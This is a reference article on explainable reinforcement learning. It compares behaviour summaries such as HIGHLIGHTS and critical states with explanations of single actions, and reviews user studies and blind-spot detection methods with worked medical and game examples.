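# Combining summaries of an agent's behaviour with explanations of its individual actions

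## What a summary of an agent and an explanation of one action each tell a reader

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning, a field of computer science, try to make learning agents understandable to the people who use them, test them or are responsible for them. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot vacuum cleaner or software that recommends drug doses. Many agents choose actions using a neural network, and most people cannot tell from the network's numbers what the agent will do next or why. Researchers have tried to help with summaries, which briefly describe the agent's overall behaviour in video clips, a diagram or text, and with local explanations, which describe why the agent took one action in one situation. Most methods provide only one of these. A smaller body of work, which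 began in the second half of the 2010s, gives the same reader both. That reader may understand the agent better or may confuse the summary with the explanation.

### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a tutorial for newcomers, describes this as a loop in which the agent takes an action, the state of the world around it changes, and it receives a reward, which is a number for how good or bad the new state is. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A trajectory is a run of consecutive states and the actions taken in them. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward along its trajectories as large as possible. The agent often receives only a partial view of the state, which OpenAI calls an observation. For example, an agent can't distinguish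 two patients who differ only in a way that no instrument records.

*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* describes an agent whose state is a set of the patient's clinical characteristics. Every two hours, the agent picks one of 36 actions, each combining a range of body temperature with a range of average blood pressure. Its main reward, given at the end, is 50 if the patient is alive at 28 days and minus 50 if not. Along the way, it also receives small rewards based on changes in the SOFA score, a hospital scale on which higher numbers mean worse organ failure. Each change is multiplied by minus 0.3, so a two-point rise gives a reward of minus 0.6.

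Rewards that arrive late make any single choice hard to judge. The Q-value deals with this. It is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The starting state is s, and a is the action the agent takes there. The reward r₀ follows immediately, r₁ comes one step later, and so on. The policy chooses every action after a. E is the expected value, an average over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. The brain-injury agent uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a survival reward of 50 that is twelve steps (one day) away counts as about 44. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would count as about 14, and the next few hours would affect the agent's choices far more than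 whether the patient lives.

The first action in the formula doesn't have to be the one the agent would choose, so Q-values can help explain a decision by comparing the action the agent took with the alternatives. The further apart the Q-values of the actions in a state are, the more the choice matters, and researchers use the size of that gap as a score of state importance.

A Q-value is also usually a learned estimate, so it can be wrong. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the update rule for one common method, Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best action available next. An agent will act on a bad estimate, so the explanation "the agent expected this drug to save the patient" can accurately report what the agent expected even when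 the drug would not save the patient. Because the Q-value is a single number, it shows how strongly the agent preferred an action, but not which features of the patient, or which of the hoped-for rewards, produced the preference.

### One prescription and many patients

*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the difference between a local explanation and a summary with a medical treatment agent. A local explanation would explain why the agent prescribed a particular medication to a particular patient. A summary would show a range of patients, or the course of their illnesses over time, along with the treatment the agent would assign to each.

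Suppose the agent orders a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient in intensive care. A local explanation might be that the patient's low blood pressure and fast heart rate weighed most in the choice, or that the agent expected better survival with the drug than with fluids alone. Both explain why the agent chose the drug, the first by the information that influenced the choice and the second by the outcome the agent expected.

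*Smart Imitator*, a paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, includes a display that summarises treatments for sepsis. The display covers 25 combinations of doses and compares what clinicians gave with what learned policies would give at low, medium and high SOFA scores. The policies mostly choose no medication or intravenous treatment alone for milder cases. They add vasopressors as severity rises, and use more of them than the clinicians did. A doctor could get a fair idea of how the policies usually treat patients from a minute with the display.

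Amir and colleagues formally define a summary as a list of k pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the agent takes in it, where k is small enough for a person to review. A summary can't show every state. A self-driving car's decisions, for example, depend on speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of several sensors, and an experienced driver will never have met or even imagined many of the combinations. A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose which states to include. The pairs also don't include reasons for the agent's actions.

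### Before the decision and after it

People also use the two accounts at different times. Amir and colleagues describe a summary as ex ante, meaning that a user receives it before relying on the agent. It helps the user choose between two agents, work alongside one, or decide how much freedom to give an agent. They describe most earlier work on explanation as ex post, meaning that it explains an action to the user after the agent has taken it.

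Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, examine what European data protection law obliges companies to disclose. They observe that an explanation given before a decision can cover only how the system works in general, because the reasons for a specific decision do not exist until the system has made it. In their example of credit scoring, the company can tell an applicant beforehand what types of data it considers, what the score is for and how lenders may use it. Afterwards it can repeat that general account and add her own score, the data that counted in her case and the weight each item carried. They allow an exception when the model is simple and the company discloses it in full, because the applicant can then work out the reasons for her own case ahead of time.

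They would have a company disclose the system's logic in advance, such as its criteria and decision trees. A summary in Amir and colleagues' sense shows the system's behaviour and leaves out the logic. A clinician who has watched an agent treat twenty simulated patients may predict its actions fairly well without knowing how it decides.

If an agent can run in a simulator, a developer can explain its individual decisions before deploying it as well as after. For example, the developer can present the agent with an invented patient, record its choice and explain that choice before the agent treats anyone, although a decision about a real patient can be explained only after that patient arrives. This makes it possible to present a summary and explanations together, and Amir and colleagues mention in passing that a summary could include explanations of the individual decisions it shows.

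### What each one leaves out

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022) argue for combining summaries with local explanations because each leaves out information that the other gives. A local explanation can show what information the agent attended to in one situation, but not how it behaves in others. A summary demonstrates the agent's behaviour across many situations, which gives a sense of its strategy but does not show what information it used to choose its actions.

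In the vasopressor example, an explanation that lists low blood pressure first is only about this patient. It doesn't rule out that the agent might withhold the drug from someone with the same blood pressure and a failing heart. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point about systems that predict loan defaults. Features can interact, so one that strongly affects some predictions may barely affect others, and a reason that is true in one case may not hold in the next. The paper also notes that designers commonly give people explanations of single predictions and leave them to work out how the system behaves overall.

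The opposite mistake, inferring the reason for one action from a summary, is easier to overlook. The brain-injury agent's designers used the SOFA score to calculate rewards during training but left it out of the state, so the agent does not receive the score when it chooses an action. A chart of its choices arranged by SOFA score, like the sepsis display, could still show a clear trend. A reader might then conclude that the agent chose a very ill patient's treatment because her score was high. That cannot be literally true, because the agent responded to other measurements, which may rise and fall with the score. Whoever drew the chart chose SOFA score as its axis, and the chart does not show which measurements the agent responded to.

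In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) call explanations that invite this sort of error "leaky" because they hide complexity that readers must know about to interpret them correctly. Someone who wants information that the explanation does not contain may supply an assumption without noticing. Xuan and colleagues wrote about predictions for individual applicants, not about agents that act over time, but their concern applies to both. They argue that a further explanation may answer a person's next question while leaving an earlier misreading in place. If so, adding a summary to a local explanation, or the reverse, will not necessarily correct the original misreading.

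### How researchers classify the methods

Researchers usually classify methods in two ways. A global method describes the whole policy, while a local method explains a single decision. An intrinsic method builds an agent that people can understand directly, while a post-hoc method explains an opaque agent after training. *TREX* (2026) still presents this as the common scheme. Saulières, whose survey first appeared in 2025, finds no consensus on it and first classifies methods by whether they are meant to explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. The split between intrinsic and post-hoc methods belongs to the separate question of how a method produces its explanation.

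He counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences, with some works counted under more than one heading. Of the policy works, 88 produce a policy in readable form, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Only 29 produce policy summaries, and 13 of those show the reader sequences of the agent's behaviour. Most of the works on single actions give one of the two kinds of answer in the vasopressor example. In 54 of them, the explanation is the features of the state that mattered, often shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the agent's visual input. In 31, it is the outcome the agent expected, and some of these use reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into one part for each kind of reward.

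Readable policies are hard to classify by what they explain. A decision tree describes the whole policy, and a reader can also follow one branch of it to see why a given patient got a given drug. Saulières classes these methods under policy, reasoning that the readable policy is the main product and the explanation of an action follows from it. This is reasonable, but a classification by target cannot settle whether one object can both summarise an agent and explain its individual actions, because that depends on what readers understand from it.

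### Three tests of a presentation

Three questions make that concrete. They are this reference's own framing, although parts of them have precedents.

A good summary should improve the reader's mental model of the agent, which the reader uses to predict what it will do. Amir and colleagues propose testing this by asking people what they expect the agent to do in situations they have not seen, and scoring common states and important states separately if necessary. Separate scores matter because someone who has learned that the treatment agent usually gives no treatment in mild cases will answer most questions about those cases correctly, but may still have no idea what it does in an emergency. Amir and colleagues also suggest recording how confident people are and checking whether confidence correlates with accuracy.

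To know why an agent took an action, a reader must understand the explanation, and the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it matches what the agent really does or computes. For example, a clinician may correctly repeat an explanation that low blood pressure led the agent to choose a vasopressor, but still misunderstand the agent if something else led to that choice. Testing this requires checking both whether the reader understands the explanation and whether the method that produced it is faithful.

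Readers can mistake a single action for a general tendency, or treat a tendency as the reason for a single action. For example, they might conclude from one prescription that the agent gives vasopressors whenever blood pressure drops, or explain that prescription by pointing to a trend on a chart. Readers who score well on questions about predictions and reasons may still make these mistakes, because those questions may not test for them. A fair test has to include questions whose correct answer is that the presentation does not settle the matter. Xuan and colleagues base their evaluation partly on this idea, measuring both whether people understand what an explanation contains and whether they recognise an inference it cannot support.

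All of this requires human readers, but few papers involve them. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 included a user study of the method they proposed.

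## Choosing important states to show (2018 to 2020)

An agent may run for many thousands of steps, but a viewer will watch for only a minute or two. Showing the run from the beginning may waste that time, since a self-driving car, for example, could spend all of it in a traffic jam. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of researchers used different criteria to write algorithms that search an agent's runs for the moments most worth watching, and tested the results on people.

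### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score state importance by the gap between the best and worst Q-values in a state. For a driver in a city, missing a turn hardly matters if the next one is nearly as good, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. In symbols:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over all actions a available in state s. Researchers studying agents that teach other agents had already used this score to decide when advice would help most.

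HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator, for 50 games in Amir and Amir's experiments, and calculates the score at every step. It keeps the top-scoring states in a priority queue, a list that always removes its lowest-scoring entry first. The queue holds k states, and Amir and Amir set k to five. Any new state can be added until the queue is full. After that, a new state must score higher than the lowest-scoring state in the queue, which it then replaces.

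Because a single state would tell a viewer little, the algorithm saves a 40-step clip for each state it keeps, made up of the 29 steps before it, the state itself and the 10 steps after it. It also waits 50 steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap. This wait can make it miss the most important state. If a ghost comes close to the player at step 100 and much closer at step 120, the algorithm may keep step 100, end the clip at step 110 and never consider step 120.

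The five top-scoring states may also be nearly identical. Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one scores higher. Suppose the summary holds four narrow escapes from ghosts, scoring between 80 and 90, and one scene of eating a power pellet, scoring 30. The agent then has another narrow escape, scoring 70. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet scene with the new escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with one of the other escapes, reject it because it scores lower, and keep the pellet scene.

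### What viewers could tell from the clips

Amir and Amir tested both algorithms on Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating a power pellet. They trained three agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. After training, the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched clips of two agents side by side, with the game score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

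The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries. One showed the opening clips of the agent's run, and the other, a frequency-based summary, drew clips at random so that common states appeared most. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with the frequency-based summary. The advantage over the frequency-based summary was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

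The opening clips misled participants most when they chose between the weakest agent and the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir think this happened because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game. Several participants described its play as risky and expected it to die first.

The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Diversity helped significantly only in the comparison between the 200-game and 400-game agents, which were the closest in score. There, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times those with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Huber and colleagues later described this in their text as a gain in telling the medium agent from the best one, but their chart caption lists the weakest and medium agents, which matches the original paper. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and plain HIGHLIGHTS did not differ significantly in the other two comparisons. Both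 beat the frequency-based summary in all three.

These results show that the clips help people pick the better of two agents. They don't show whether viewers understood why an agent acted as it did or could predict what it would do in a new situation. Amir and Amir leave the question of prediction to future work. Viewers were also poor judges of how much they had learned. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with the frequency-based summary but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people feel a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

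HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is still the usual video-summary baseline for newer methods. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with summaries written by a language model. They analysed answers from 192 participants, who were asked to match a summary to one of three short videos of agents unlocking a door in a simple grid world. Accuracy did not differ significantly between clips and text on any of the three questions. Even so, 75.5% of participants preferred the text, and *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports the same preference. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the two methods, since one of the agents acted at random.

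### What different scores select

The HIGHLIGHTS score depends on the worst action available, which may be one the agent would never take. This became a problem when Huber and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents that play the Atari version of Ms. Pacman from the pixels on the screen. Amir and Amir's player had at most four moves. The Atari controller allows nine, including doing nothing and four diagonals, and some of them overlap: in many states "left" and "up-left" have the same effect. Huber and colleagues found that two of their three agents clearly neglected some actions. An agent that has hardly tried an action has little basis for estimating its Q-value, which may be far too low, and the gap between best and worst then says little about the state. They used a different gap instead:

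I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two states. The table gives invented Q-values for an agent with four actions. The last column shows a third score, the best Q-value minus the average, which another group used in 2018.

| Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.8, 9.7, −40 | 50 | 0.2 | 12.6 |
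| 10, 4, 4, 3.9 | 6.1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 10, 9.9, −40, −40 | 50 | 0.1 | 25.0 |

The top row is like driving across an empty bridge, where swerving over the edge would be a disaster but almost any other action is fine. Best minus worst gives this state a high score, so it can fill a summary with dangers that the agent was never likely to run into. In the middle row, one action is clearly better than the rest, though none is terrible. Best minus second-best ranks this state first because it gives high scores to states with a single right action.

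The bottom row shows a weakness of the newer score. Two actions are safe and two are fatal. If the safe ones are "left" and "up-left", and they do the same thing, the player has only one way out. Best minus second-best still scores the state near zero, because it counts the duplicates as two good options. Huber and colleagues dropped the old formula because of overlapping actions, but such actions can distort the new one too.

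All three scores rely on the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. The scores also cannot be expected to reveal an agent's blind spots, where it cannot tell real situations apart and its chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of them.

*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) tested the HIGHLIGHTS score by averaging it over whole trajectories and using it to rank good and bad runs saved during training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs all lasted until the 1,000-step time limit and earned an average reward of 117. The researchers then multiplied each state's score by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal. The new top five averaged a reward of 207 and took 319 steps. This seems to count against the original score, although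 the two rankings hardly differed in Acrobot, a simpler task.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that their weighted score is better, which is true for finding successful runs. But someone deciding whether to trust an agent also needs to see its failures, and a summary of its five best landings would hide every crash. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show which ranking would teach viewers more.

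### Critical states and when to take over

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and, if so, when to take control from it. They call a state critical if the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. Saulières lists eight works that summarise agents using critical states, though their definitions of the term differ.

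Huang and colleagues give two ways to find these states. The first looks at the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions. If the entropy is below a chosen threshold, the state is critical. This works only if the agent acts randomly when nothing is at stake. Many trained agents pick a definite action everywhere, which would make every state critical, so the researchers used a training method that rewards randomness as well as success. The second way uses the score in the last column of the table:

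max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Here t is again a chosen threshold, and the average represents what would happen if the agent acted at random. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable because an agent could learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

To build a summary, they recorded 10,000 steps, took the most critical tenth of the states and grouped these into ten clusters by similarity. They then showed the most critical state from each cluster. Clustering serves much the same purpose as the similarity check in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

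A viewer is supposed to learn from both the states she sees and the ones that are missing. If a self-driving car's critical states include no red lights, she should suspect that it hasn't learned to stop for them. The first study used the game Pong to test whether people make this kind of inference, with 72 participants in six groups. Five groups each saw a set of critical states that the researchers had chosen by hand. One set was correct, and each of the others had a planted error. The sixth group read only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases".

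People reacted strongly when they saw the agent take a wrong action. They trusted it less, were less willing to deploy it and more often thought it needed help. Leaving out a critical state had no significant effect on any of these judgements. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Viewers may also have had good reason to read little into a missing state, since a short summary has to leave out most states. Almost half of those who saw the correct set still said they would take control in a critical state similar to one the agent had just handled well.

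The second study used a driving simulator and 60 participants. One policy had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations. For each policy, participants saw either its critical states, a one-minute recording or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the less trained policy. They also rated it as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant.

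People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control in critical situations, whichever policy was driving. Huang and colleagues describe this as building trust. But the worse policy fails in at least two of the seven critical situations they tested, so some of the extra trust may have been misplaced, even though the summary helped people see which policy was worse.

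### Looking beyond the Q-value gap

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a gap in Q-values captures only one of the things a viewer might want to see. They collect statistics from the agent's runs and select several kinds of moment:

- Frequent and infrequent states are those the agent visits most and least often.
- Certain and uncertain states depend on how evenly the agent spreads its actions. The measure is −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N, where p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a and N is the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it does everything equally often.
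- Minima and maxima are states that the agent values no more, or no less, than every state that can come next. They tend to show it in trouble or doing well.
- Sequences follow the agent's likely route from a minimum to a maximum, so that a viewer sees it get out of difficulty.

They tested these on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across floating logs to reach a lilypad. One agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. Another detected cars from so far away that it was overcautious on the road, and it reached level 2. The third received a penalty of 10,000 points for dying in the river, and it never reached a lilypad or got past level 1.

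The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, with all three agents shown side by side. Most kinds had four clips of about five seconds each. Sequeira and Gervasio described the agents as "players" so that people would think the players were human. The questions included whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers scored the answers against the agents' results in 2,000 test games, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible mismatch. The table shows how well people judged the three agents relative to one another.

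| Clips in the summary | Reaches advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Certain states only | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Summaries of frequent states gave people an accurate idea of which agents would get far but a poor idea of which needed help. Infrequent states did the reverse, and a mixture of the two did well on both. The summary with one clip of every kind gave poor results and left people the least confident, so more variety was not always better. Sequeira and Gervasio think that seeing so many kinds of clip confused people. Showing only states where the agent was certain what to do worked about as well as the frequent-infrequent mixture, so people could rank these three agents without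 seeing them struggle.

The river-fearing agent shows that clips can't convey why an agent acts as it does. It usually died when a car hit it after it had reached the grass between the road and the river. It stayed near the cars because it rated jumping towards the river far below any other action, but a viewer could easily conclude that it was bad at avoiding cars. Participants tended to think it needed practice everywhere, when its difficulty was getting onto the logs. The study's scoring could not have counted the right answer as correct, because it measured the need for practice by where an agent died, and this agent never died in the river. Sequeira and Gervasio say that their summaries are not explanations, although they help people interpret what an agent does.

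*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts several of their statistics, without the clips, to assess learning algorithms in a simulation of epidemic control.

### Important states are not typical states

Most of the moments these methods look for are rare. *CARL* (2025), a paper on training language-model agents, reports an experiment with an agent that searches for answers to questions. It measured how much the final result changed when the agent chose its action again in each of 294 states from 70 tasks. The result hardly changed in more than half of the states and varied a great deal in about a tenth. A summary that shows only that tenth will give a viewer a good view of the decisions that matter but a misleading impression of how the agent usually behaves.

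In an invented example, a driving agent runs for 10,000 steps and comes close to a collision in 50 of them, or 0.5%. A summary uses an importance score to select five clips, three of which show near-collisions. A viewer who treats the clips as a fair sample will conclude that near-collisions make up 60% of the agent's driving, 120 times the true rate. Most people would probably guess lower, but they couldn't tell from the clips whether the true figure is one step in ten or one in a thousand.

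A frequency-based summary has the opposite fault. It represents ordinary driving fairly but is likely to leave out what the agent does in danger. If it consists of five single steps drawn at random, there is a 97.5% chance that none is a near-collision.

Importance clips can also mislead her about how well the agent copes. Suppose it crashes in one of its 50 near-collisions, and that one is among the three she sees. She has watched it fail in one dangerous moment out of three, but the true rate is one in 50.

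Some of Amir and Amir's participants reasoned from single events. Those comparing the 200-game and 400-game agents often mentioned that the weaker one "gets caught by the ghosts at least once" in its clips. They were right that it was weaker, but a better agent can get caught too, and one capture is weak evidence of how often that happens.

The Frogger study also asked people where each player normally spends its time, which is the closest thing to a test of frequency judgements. For the well-tuned agent, the answers of people who saw frequent states matched the record almost exactly, with a mismatch of 0.03, compared with 0.45 for those who saw only minima. For the overcautious agent, however, the mismatch was 0.55 for people who saw frequent states and only 0.04 for those who saw uncertain states, so showing frequent states doesn't guarantee that people will get the proportions right.

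### Ways to correct the impression

Making the clips more diverse would probably remove some of the repeated near-collisions, but the viewer still wouldn't know how common near-collisions are. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares how similar two states are and doesn't measure how often each kind occurs, so its five clips could show five different rare events.

The Frogger results in the table give better support to a mixture of common and rare states. The mixture is not a complete solution, though, because half its clips show rare events, which take up far less than half of the agent's time. On the question of where the river-fearing agent spent its time, the mixture had a mismatch of 0.50, compared with 0.07 for frequent states alone. Sequeira and Gervasio did not test whether these differences in accuracy were statistically significant, so the exact ranking of the summaries is somewhat uncertain.

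The best states to show also depend on what the viewer wants to do. Amir and Amir suggest that someone choosing between two agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently. Other researchers choose examples that would let a viewer reconstruct the policy, which favours typical behaviour.

The most direct remedy is to tell the viewer how often each situation occurs. Amir and Amir recommend this so that people don't give single events too much or too little weight, but their experiments did not include it. In the driving example, a label on a clip might read "Near-collision. About 1 step in 200. Selected because the choice of action mattered." Counting exact states isn't enough to produce this label, because an agent's exact state may never recur. Someone has to decide which states are similar enough to count as near-collisions.

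Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding statistics on the agent's overall performance and short descriptions of what each clip shows, but they did not test either idea. Huang and colleagues nearly tested the first in their Pong study, but they told one group the agent's 95% win rate and showed the critical states to the others, so no participant got both.

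## Finding the states where an agent errs without knowing it (2018)

An agent can make a serious mistake in a state where its Q-values don't indicate a problem, because it lacks the information that would reveal the danger. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in the same year as HIGHLIGHTS, describes a way to find such states with outside help. The researchers wanted the agent to know when to ask for assistance, but their method is also relevant to deciding what a summary should show.

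### Situations that look the same to the agent

The paper's example is a self-driving car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, the agent can't tell an ambulance from a big white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator won't help. Changing the policy won't solve the problem either, because the agent picks one action for each state it perceives, so it would have to pull over for every big white car or for none.

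To define a blind spot, Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish the real situation, s_real, from the state the agent perceives, s_sim. Many real situations can map to one perceived state. The agent's policy, π_sim, picks an action from the perceived state, and a function A gives 0 if that action is acceptable in the real situation and 1 if it isn't. A perceived state is a blind spot if at least one real situation that maps to it satisfies

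A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1

A single bad case makes a state a blind spot, even if 999 of every 1,000 vehicles that look the same to the agent are ordinary cars. But an agent that can't tell a red car from a blue one has no blind spot as long as the same action suits both. Read literally, the condition also covers cases where the agent perceives everything it needs and still acts badly. The 2018 experiments avoid this complication by starting with an agent that has learned the best policy for its simulator.

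The aim is a blind-spot map, which gives the probability that each perceived state is a blind spot, including states the agent has never visited. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, the agent may be unable to recognise an ambulance but able to perceive size, and ambulances tend to be large.

### Labels from an oracle

The information comes from an oracle, which is a person or a better-equipped system that perceives the real situation. The most natural arrangement is corrections, in which the agent acts while the oracle watches and steps in when an action is unacceptable. In demonstrations, the oracle does the task itself, and the agent notes each state where it would have acted differently. The oracle can then review those differences and judge which of the agent's actions would have been acceptable. For comparison, Ramakrishnan and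 colleagues also had the oracle give feedback on situations drawn at random.

All of these labels are unreliable. The oracle labels a real situation, but the agent can only attach the label to the state it perceives. If the agent can't tell a white car from an ambulance, ten "acceptable" labels from encounters with white cars don't show that the same action is acceptable near an ambulance. Comparing actions can also flag harmless differences. If the oracle brakes where the agent would have changed lanes, the agent records a possible error, even though changing lanes may also have been fine.

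To combine the labels, the researchers use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for estimating the truth from unreliable judgements. It starts with the average label for each state as a first guess. From these guesses it estimates what share of states are blind spots and how often blind spots and safe states receive each label. It then uses those rates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the answers settle. When the oracle judges the agent's actions directly, a safe state can never receive an "unacceptable" label, so the researchers fix that rate at zero. In that case, a state with n "acceptable" labels and no others is a blind spot with probability

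P = αqⁿ / (αqⁿ + 1 − α)

Here α is the share of states that are blind spots, and q is how often a blind spot receives an "acceptable" label. With invented values of 0.2 for α and 0.8 for q, four acceptable labels lower the probability that a state is a blind spot to 9%, and twenty lower it to 0.3%. But the algorithm uses a single q for all blind spots. If only one in 1,000 of these vehicles is an ambulance, the right q for that state is 0.999, and twenty acceptable labels should leave the probability at almost 20%. The method could therefore become too confident that a state with a rare hazard is not a blind spot.

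The researchers then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots in unvisited states. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could be right most of the time by labelling every state safe, so they repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are the same size. This makes the forest flag too many states. To correct for that, they hold back 30% of the data and choose a probability threshold that flags a share of those states about equal to the estimated share of blind spots. When a state's predicted probability passes the threshold, the agent asks the oracle what to do.

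### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games, each with a "real-world" version containing something the agent couldn't perceive. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The real-world version adds bad fruit, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly underneath it. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes. In the real-world version, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them.

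The oracle was also a program, with Q-values learned from full information. It accepted an action if the action's Q-value was close enough to the best one. A strict version accepted only the best action, while a lenient version, used for the results in the table, rejected only the larger mistakes. The F1 score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the map flags, and a perfect score is 1.

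| Source of labels | Catcher: F1 on unseen states | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks, comparing actions | 0.833 | – | – |
| Random checks, judging the agent's action | 0.700 | – | – |
| Corrections | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, comparing actions | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
| None: agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
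| None: agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Random checks worked best in Catcher because they covered the whole game. Demonstrations did badly because the oracle, a skilled player, moves away from bad fruit early, so the agent gets no labels from the places where its own policy would take it. Corrections, which follow the agent's policy, did better. In FlappyBird, they recovered more than half of the reward that the agent lost by never asking.

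Reviewing the demonstrations removes false alarms, but it left the agent worse off than if it had never asked for help. At the start of a flight towards a copper pipe, the oracle flies low and the agent would fly higher. The lenient oracle judges the agent's action acceptable at that point, so the state is marked as safe on the map. The agent then climbs without asking for help into the danger zone, where it has no labels because the oracle never went there. Without the review, the agent would have treated the early difference as a warning and asked. The strict oracle accepts no differences, so its review removes no warnings, and the agent's reward with review was −151.

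This explains why the agent got so little help, but not why its reward of −373 is lower than the −316 for never asking. The few instructions it received may have left the bird in positions that its own policy handled badly. The gap may also be due to chance, since the paper gives no margin of error for these rewards.

In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) improved the results by extending "unacceptable" labels to the states the agent would probably reach next, and by adding corrections to demonstrations. They also found that a more accurate map can make an agent less safe. In Catcher, they replaced the perfect demonstrator with one that picked any acceptable action. The accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48% to 93%, but the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, so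 the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. They left tests with human oracles to future work.

### Why importance scores miss these errors

HIGHLIGHTS and related methods calculate a state's importance from the agent's own Q-values. If two situations give the agent the same input, they get the same Q-values and the same importance score. The invented numbers below compare the agent's estimates with those of a fully informed observer.

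| Situation | Whose Q-values | Keep driving | Pull over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White car | Agent | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ambulance | Agent | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| White car | Informed observer | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ambulance | Informed observer | −50 | 9 | 59 |

The ambulance is by far the most important of these situations, but the agent's score for it is no higher than for an ordinary car. Changing the formula doesn't help, because every formula starts from the same two numbers. Showing the states where the agent is uncertain doesn't help either, because, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper, the agent is confident when it makes these mistakes.

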